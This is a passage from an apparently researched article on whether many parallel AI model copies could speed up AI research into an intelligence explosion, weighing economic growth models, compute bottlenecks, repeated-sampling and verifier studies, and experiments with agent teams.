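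Chu and Evans (2021), in "Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science", used 90 million papers to compare whole fields instead of teams. In fields that publish more papers each year, citations concentrate on already famous work, and new papers are less likely to become central. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers rely on work they already know.

Neither study measures λ, and citations are an imperfect sign of progress. A company could avoid the problem with large teams by dividing 10,000 copies into 2,000 groups of five. The problem with large fields is harder to avoid, because somebody still has to notice which of the 2,000 groups has found something important. Copies read much faster than people, but they might not recognise that an unfamiliar idea is important.

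### Do human figures apply to copies?

Copies of a model have some advantages over new employees. A field that expands quickly usually has to hire less talented people, so doubling the staff does not double the talent, whereas every copy has the same ability. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new copies can start with all the project's notes in view and share code and experiment records directly. They also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. For these reasons, he thinks switching from people to copies could bring a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once.

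Copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. He considers the lack of variety among today's copies a severe limitation, but expects that developers will eventually be able to make copies more varied than a human team by training them differently.

We therefore can't tell from the human figures whether λ is higher or lower for copies. Experiments that put different numbers of agents on the same problem are better evidence, and Naam argues that the returns in them are far smaller than Chan and colleagues assume. He also questions the standard equation, in which every doubling of researchers gives the same percentage gain, however many there already are. If each doubling instead added the same fixed amount, as in a logarithmic curve, then for any β above zero the gains would eventually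 fall behind the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

A simpler reason to distrust the equation at very large numbers is that, with enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in any amount of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists fitted the equation to economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has checked it against a thousandfold increase.

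Trammell's remedy is to cap the number of researchers who can be useful with the tools available at the time. In his example, engineers cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to make changes, test them and then make more. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would raise the cap. If the cap rises as fast as the number of copies, the usual condition for acceleration still applies. If it rises more slowly than the number of copies but faster than the technology as a whole improves, progress accelerates, but later. If it rises more slowly than the technology improves, automation can raise the growth rate but not keep it rising forever. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

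### When experiments run short

Economists often represent a pair of inputs, such as researchers and the compute for their experiments, with this formula:

research effort = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, and ρ (rho) describes how well labour can substitute for it. At ρ = 1, an extra unit of labour is as good as an extra unit of compute. As ρ falls, each input becomes less useful without more of the other. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but if it is below 1, they soon reach a limit on how much this helps.

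In the next table, labour (L) and compute for experiments (K) both start at 1. Labour then increases 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. The table assumes no loss from duplicated work.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
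| 0 | 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |

At ρ = −1, the first few extra copies provide nearly all the benefit, and a company with a million copies would work hardly any faster than one with a few dozen. The limit is much higher at ρ = −0.2, the value Davidson uses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He notes that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would then speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year of progress would take about 12 days.

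In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other. Using 27 observations, each for one company in one year, Whitfill and Wu estimated that σ was 2.58.

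They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. These experiments become more expensive as the leading models grow, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even as chips became cheaper. On that assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

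If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and progress can explode only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. The same 27 observations therefore support either conclusion, depending on how large experiments have to be.

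The available data are not good enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the version with large experiments, this assumes that the number of experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap between their figures shows how little outsiders know about K.

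One reply to Whitfill and Wu is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow together, so neither becomes a bottleneck, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β. This holds if experiments stay the same size. If researchers always have to test ideas near the scale of the latest model, their larger experiments use up the compute that better software saves.

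Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation but hold its accuracy fixed. If copies became steadily better at extrapolating, they could learn more from the same chips. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and a copy may be unable to discover this without training a large model.

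Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, σ = 1. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes to compute, so under standard assumptions labour accounts for only a third of the response. This divides r by three, which lowers their estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, and the feedback loop fades. The correction matters more than most of the arguments about λ, and it applies even if compute is not an absolute limit.

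Even unlimited chips would not remove every delay. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, and the longest runs take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but they do not know how far that can go.

### When some tasks still need people

The models so far assume that copies can do everything a researcher does. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the tasks it can't do limit overall progress.

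*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a formula for the limit. Suppose copies can do a share α of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. With unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of people and σ now describes how well one task can substitute for another. If no task can substitute for any other, σ is zero. Copies that do 90% of the tasks then allow at most a tenfold increase, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 100 times, and if the copies can do 99% of the tasks, it rises to 10,000 times.

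Even with these limits, a company could outperform its original team many times over in volume without removing people from the process. But at σ = 0.5, a million copies that can do half the tasks would increase capacity at most fourfold. Buying more chips would not raise that limit, because the copies would need to be able to do more of the tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, a model by Davidson and others shows that automation can in principle spread fast enough to keep the tasks AI cannot yet do from stopping an explosion, at least when AI improves chips as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

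### What drives the different forecasts

Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible once AI can do all of the research. They expect the extra labour to shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to perhaps one or two. The pace of later doublings depends on r. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days.

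Forethought favours values above 1, based on historical estimates that include 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Computer chess, at 0.8, is an exception. Forethought's case depends most on attributing these returns to labour alone, although compute was also growing. It treats fixed compute and long training runs as obstacles that researchers could plausibly work around. Dividing the estimates by three, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would bring all of them well below 1 except the one for logic puzzles.

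Chan and colleagues rely on the same kind of evidence, and their tenfold speed-up holds only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears. They state these conditions and call the evidence on compute mixed. They also assume that better training methods, which make copies more capable rather than more numerous, increase the effective number of researchers in proportion. This assumption could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A thousand mediocre researchers may never do the work of one brilliant one, in which case improving ability is worth more than the equation allows.

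Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating λ and β separately. They ask how much a slightly better model would have to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself, and multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, which they estimate at 1
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable, which is unknown
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve, which they estimate at 6.5

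The product has to exceed 1, so the unknown quantity has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Capability is measured on Epoch AI's index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point by taking the fourfold productivity increase from AI that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

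The gap between 15% and 9% makes the comparison look more secure than it is. The value of 1 for the response to research effort is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a recent estimate by Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of training are included. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

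Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader abilities that other work requires. The feedback loop can accelerate even if only the algorithm-improving abilities improve. Copies that are good at making training cheaper could keep doing so while their skill at less measurable work improves slowly. This loop could also stall. If training has two necessary stages that cost the same and copies can improve only one of them, reducing that stage's cost to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call a loop that accelerates and then stalls a "growth spurt", and expect growth spurts mostly where a program can check with little compute whether a change has helped.

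## Experiments with copies working independently

The economic models rely on human research to estimate how much extra researchers add, but experiments can test copies directly. In the simplest experiments, many copies attempt the same problem without communicating, and the experimenter keeps the best result. This works very well if a single copy occasionally succeeds and a program can reliably recognise the success. Without such a program, the gains tend to stop early, in some experiments after about a hundred attempts.

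### The chance of at least one success

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k separate attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0.1 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
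| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a team needs about 4,600 attempts to be 99% sure of at least one success. If each attempt takes ten hours and an agent-hour costs $11, one of the earlier estimates for GPT-6 Astra, the total cost is about $500,000, which is cheap for an important result. But if the chance of success is zero, no budget is large enough, and the team may not find out, because 10,000 failures in a row are almost as likely when the chance is one in a million as when it is zero.

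Experiments with independent copies can show whether running many copies makes a rare success reliable, but not whether a group of copies can achieve something that no single copy could. Each winning answer comes from one copy, which might have found it alone with enough luck. The copies could still solve harder problems than a human team can, if each copy has a small chance of solving a problem that the team would never solve.

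### Why real curves are flatter

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On competitive programming problems, a small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts.

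The SWE-bench result slightly overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, because the same tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them. A programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests.

Coverage also rises more slowly than the formula seems to predict. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in it 27% of the time, so ten attempts should solve 96% of the problems, but they solve only 61%. The formula is correct for each problem but overestimates coverage when applied to an average. Suppose a test has two problems, one that the model solves half the time and one that it solves once in a thousand tries. The average is about 25%, which gives 94% coverage after ten attempts. But the model will almost certainly solve the first problem and almost certainly not the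 second, so coverage is about 50%. In Iyengar's example, the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this affects the whole curve. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But if a test contains enough problems with a tiny chance p of being solved in one attempt, the average failure rate across the test shrinks only as a power of k. For example, if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Each tenfold increase in attempts then removes about nine tenths of the remaining failures. With more very hard problems, it might remove only half.

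### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Copies share their parameters, so each has the same chance of solving a given problem. If the model misunderstands the problem, that chance is low for every copy, and one copy's failure is evidence that the next will fail too.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solve each MATH problem. Dividing the attempts between the two models solved 1.6 percentage points more problems, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been unrelated.

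Coding agents also tend to solve and fail the same problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51. The two best systems solved 396 each, so if successes were spread at random, all ten would have shared fewer than 50 solved problems. Some of this overlap arises because some problems are easier than others. Faulty tests may also explain some of the shared failures. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same solution.

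Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of shared mistakes, because they show which wrong answer a model chose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. These are different models from different companies, so the errors of copies of a single model are probably even more alike.

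Research also needs a variety of ideas, which is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. If each model had a distinctive style, they would all have come from one. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, and that answers to the same request naturally resemble one another. They still found some similarity under a stricter comparison, but leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A company with 10,000 copies could easily vary their prompts, though the varied answers might not include a good one.

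Training can change how much repeated attempts help. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) followed a model during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but its success rate with 256 attempts fell. The training had made it more reliable on problems it could already solve and less likely to find solutions to the others. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite for agents that use tools. The trained agent's lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts, mainly because training had made the agent better at combining the information it retrieved. The second result is more relevant to research agents, since they also use tools over many steps.

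### Choosing among the attempts

Coverage is useful only if somebody can find the right answer among the wrong ones. An imperfect checker also accepts some wrong answers, and these accumulate along with the right ones.

Let t be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the team picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar shows that the chance of a right pick can never exceed

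tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p))

however many copies the team runs. The next table applies this to a problem with p = 0.001 and a checker that accepts every right answer.

| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts (f) | Highest possible chance of a right pick |
| ---: | ---: |
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% |

Here, even a checker that is wrong only once in a hundred times reduces near-certainty to 9%. The checker has to be more accurate when successes are rarer. This is a serious difficulty for the claim, because large numbers of copies are most useful when successes are rare.

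Commonly used software tests are much less accurate than that. Iyengar checked solutions to simple programming problems with a basic set of tests and then with a more thorough one. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are apparently harder to catch, so running copies of one may require more accurate checking.

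Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, and their accepted solutions are more trustworthy overall. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) calculated that many weaker models, given unlimited attempts checked by the basic tests, would still be less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. When they accounted for the harm a wrong solution can do, such as a bug that reaches customers, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems still unsolved after that many attempts tend to be hard, and an accepted solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

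Checkers also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues tested known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, and on 35 of the problems some of those solutions failed. This is usually less harmful than accepting wrong answers, because the team can run more attempts until a right one passes.

When no test can check the answers, the simplest way to choose one is a majority vote. This fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30% of the copies give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Brown and colleagues tried voting and a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers, on the MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt got right, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The share for which these methods chose a right answer rose at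 most from 40.50% to 41.41%. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Models can also judge answers. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight models on answers to MATH-500, another set of competition problems. A judge chosen at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Asking more judges did not help, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and asking for nine verdicts instead of one raised success by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

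Judges do better on software, where they can read a record of what the agent did. In *FunDM* (2026), a model acting as judge chose among about eight attempts at each of 100 coding tasks that had at least one passing attempt. It solved 74 tasks, while choosing at random would have solved 55, so it achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement. The improvement over a whole set of tasks is smaller, because the choice makes no difference on the many tasks where the attempts all pass or all fail. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), this happened on roughly half the SWE-bench Verified problems when three models had 16 attempts at each.

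More attempts can make the result worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses what happens when a team submits the answer that a reward model scores highest. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few attempts, the top score probably belongs to a right answer. With thousands, it probably belongs to a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. If right answers score three points higher on average, and the standard deviation is one point for right answers and two for wrong ones, the switch comes at roughly 90 attempts according to the paper's formula.

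### When every attempt gets a score

Many problems in AI research have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. A program can measure how fast a piece of code runs or how accurately a model predicts, and the team keeps the best version.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 separate agents on each of 12 such tasks, including machine learning, structural design and code for AI chips. Each agent used the model Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94% of the improvement achieved by the full group, and 50 agents achieved 81 to 100%.

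If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for ten agents, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. On a task of classifying points in a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of ten should therefore score about 70, and Wang and colleagues measured 69.1. By the same calculation, going from ten agents to 100 adds 11 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds fewer than nine. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so returns diminish even faster than on the logarithmic curve in the debate over economic models. But these agents all did the same task. A company could give its copies a thousand different tasks, so we can't infer from this result how much more work they could do in total.

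Using a better model can help far more than running extra copies. On a task that required writing a long mathematical proof in a form a computer can check, the best of 100 Qwen agents scored 19 out of 100. Five agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, reached 47.9 and cost slightly less.

### Many short attempts or a few long ones

A team with a fixed budget can start many short attempts, which suits problems that a model can solve in one go, or let a few run longer, which suits problems where each step depends on the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long chains of simple steps. Taking a majority vote at every step helped slightly, but much less than using the same number of tokens to reason before answering.

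On short programming problems, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found little difference between eight quick attempts and one attempt with a long stretch of reasoning. The quick attempts scored 1.3 percentage points higher on one set of problems, 1.3 points lower on another and almost the same on a third.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published an early comparison of AI agents and human experts working for hours on RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The agents did better when both had little time, but the experts gained more from additional hours. Later agents still gain little from long sessions on some tasks. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling the agents' time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Running twice as many six-hour agents gave a better result for the same cost.

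In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured when starting again is better than continuing a long session. They used Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one group makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the first group wins. Every tenfold increase in separate attempts therefore gains 400 points, whatever the task. A long session is worth continuing only if it gains more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in its length.

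Liu and colleagues ran four agent systems on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several systems improved faster than the 400-point rate at first, but at the largest budgets all four had fallen below it overall. On a shape-packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. A 264-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons. They suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then has trouble abandoning it, so a fresh copy may do better because it can choose a different one.

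The best human programmers, by contrast, gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before in seven programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days. Liu and colleagues also ran agents on one of these contests. The agents mostly stopped improving within three days, and the top ten people eventually overtook them. The comparison probably exaggerates how well people sustain progress, because it includes only contestants who finished near the top, not those who got stuck.

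## Experiments with copies working together

Copies that work separately can waste time rediscovering what another copy has already found, so researchers have tested teams of agents that share findings as they work. When a program can score every attempt, small teams often beat the same number of separate agents, sometimes by a lot. In most experiments the gains shrink beyond about ten agents, and on tasks that are hard to divide, a team can do worse than a single agent.

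### Ways to organise a team, and their costs

Developers mostly use three arrangements. In a coordinated team, one agent divides the task, gives the parts to helpers and combines their results. In a team of peers, no agent is in charge and the agents send messages to one another. Agents can also use a shared store, such as a folder or a message board, where each one posts its findings and reads the others'.

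Communication uses tokens, because one agent has to write each message and others have to read it. A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) uses this count as an upper limit on how many pairs might have to communicate. Ten agents make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and a million make about 500 billion. A team with a coordinator needs far fewer connections, but the coordinator has to read all the helpers' results, which may not fit into its context.

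An agent in a team also sees less of the work than an agent working alone, because it has only its own part and the other agents' summaries rather than the whole history. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

Mistakes can also spread if a helper misreads a file and reports a false result that the rest of the team builds on. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied about 17-fold when nobody checked the agents' separate outputs before combining them, and about fourfold when a coordinator did.

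### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line work. In one kind of team, the agents never communicated. The others used a coordinator, messages between peers, or both. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Each team got the same total compute as the single agent, so its members had to share it.

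A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide because one agent can look up a company's sales while another looks up its debts. A team of peers scored 9.2% higher than one agent on web browsing. Every kind of team scored lower than a single agent in the planning game, by 39 to 70%. Each step of a plan depends on the steps before it, so the agents could do little in parallel but still had to coordinate.

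Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent was already right more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room for improvement and the coordination overhead was no lower. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the formula Kim and colleagues fitted explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. However, it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it.

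Pooled results from other studies are no more encouraging. *PACE* (2026) found that multi-agent systems beat a single agent that answered once in 37% of 358 comparisons. When the single agent could make several attempts, that share fell to 24% of 360 comparisons. One study supplied half of the 358 comparisons, but excluding it does not change the 24% figure much. Another study in the collection found that teams did better when each agent could reason for only 100 tokens, but a single agent did better from 500 tokens upward. Some of the apparent benefits of teamwork may therefore come from comparing a team with an agent that had too few tokens to reason with.

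Giving agents different roles doesn't necessarily help either. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on 134 simulated household tasks. Both solved 73.9% of them, even when the team used two to three times as much compute.

Teams do much better on a task that divides naturally into separate parts. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents had to program robots on two floors of a building to take efficient routes without colliding. Robots on different floors couldn't collide, and each team member saw only one floor. The team met the targets for both floors in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for a single agent that saw both floors, and the team typically finished about ten minutes sooner.

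Research includes work that can be split among copies and work that has to be done in sequence. A company can test 50 training methods in parallel, but a researcher who wants to know why the best one works usually has to see the result of each experiment before choosing the next.

### Small teams against separate copies

In September 2026, Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley published *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, which compares agents working in teams with agents working separately, all using the same model and instructions. Team members shared a folder containing a log of messages, a list of failed approaches and a record of scores. Each member had to start with an approach that no one else on the team had claimed. It could switch to another member's approach only if that approach had produced a clearly better result, and it had to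 keep one variation of its own.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar grid games. The scores below are averages over all the games. The last column gives the number of agents that would have to work separately for the chance of at least one succeeding to match the team's success rate.

| Agents | Separate agents | Team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
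| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

All the five-agent teams' successes came from four games. On one of these, LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. After 64 failures, a single agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, at least one of five agents working separately would succeed about 21% of the time, far below the teams' 65%.

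The teams also used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. Park and colleagues therefore gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as a whole team had. On LP85 it still did far worse than the team. But when the team had to share the moves normally allowed to one agent, it did worse than that agent, because each member needs enough time to discover something worth sharing.

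This is some of the best evidence that a team can do what its members cannot alone, though it applies to a particular model. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra easily succeed on the same benchmark. For these games, waiting for a better model would have helped more than forming a team.

The second task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. Park and colleagues gave 60 separate agents and 20 teams of three the same three hours, so both groups had the same number of agent-hours. The best separate agent's program filled 88.3% of the rectangle on average, and the best team's program filled 94.5%. The previous record was 89.4%.

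According to the logs, the winning team got its result by improving on one agent's idea. That agent noticed that its method left holes and suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible. Its own version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. A third counted contact with the walls as well. The strongest separate agent also tried maximising contact but didn't get as far with it in three hours.

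The third task is closer to AI research. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to build the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The team reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for agents working separately. The best human solution that Park and colleagues knew of, an open-source model from 2024, came to 2,461 bytes in their format. Few people may have tried to beat it, so the comparison with separate agents is more informative than the comparison with the human record. Late in the run, one agent took the lead by combining part of its own design, which was too large to win, with another agent's design.

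A program scored the results of all these tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents may not be able to tell whether they are making progress, teams of two did no better than two separate agents. Without a reliable score, an agent may abandon a good solution because another agent sounds confident about a worse one. The objection from proof solvers therefore applies to teams too. Agents that communicate still need a checker, and may need one even more if they build on each other's work.

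Wang and colleagues also tested teams on the 12 tasks they had given to separate agents, described in the last section. Each team had ten agents, which shared a message board for 12 hours. On the task of classifying points in a network, a team scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. The same pattern held on eight of the 12 tasks.

A single agent scored 52.1 on that task, which was already above Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold, yet the team still gained a lot. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the score measures points while the threshold is a share of correct answers. Even so, the threshold seems to apply less well to long tasks where agents can keep improving a solution.

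Working in teams also helped Qwen agents compete with a stronger model. On the mathematical proof task, five GPT-5.6 Sol agents had easily beaten 100 Qwen agents working separately, but eight teams of Qwen agents scored 52.0 to the Sol agents' 47.9 at the same price. Qwen teams beat the stronger model at equal cost on four of the eight tasks for which Wang and colleagues had enough data.

### What happens as teams grow

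Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. Scores fell on all four when a team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on every task, by 8 to 30%. On two tasks, even 100 agents that never communicated beat the team of 100.

This is partly because ten teams provide ten results to choose from, and the best of ten is usually well above average, whereas one large team gets only one try. Large groups also tend to settle on a single solution and stop exploring.

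Large groups of agents can also fail when they have to agree. In one game, each agent sees part of a national flag and discusses with the others which country the flag belongs to. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard got the best results with 16 agents. Smaller groups didn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones divided into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. The best group size probably depends on the task, so 16 may not be the best number for research.

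Wu and colleagues tested between 1 and 32 agents on web programming tasks, using a Kimi model. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, and the researchers call the low point the most efficient team size. But each agent may have used fewer tokens because it had less to do, and the total number of tokens rose throughout. This part of the experiment also didn't measure the quality of the software or the time taken, so it can't show that eight agents produce the best software.

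According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, compares setups with 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Performance improved most between 1 and 10. When given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. So in this test, adding agents beyond the first ten mostly sped up the work rather than improving the results.

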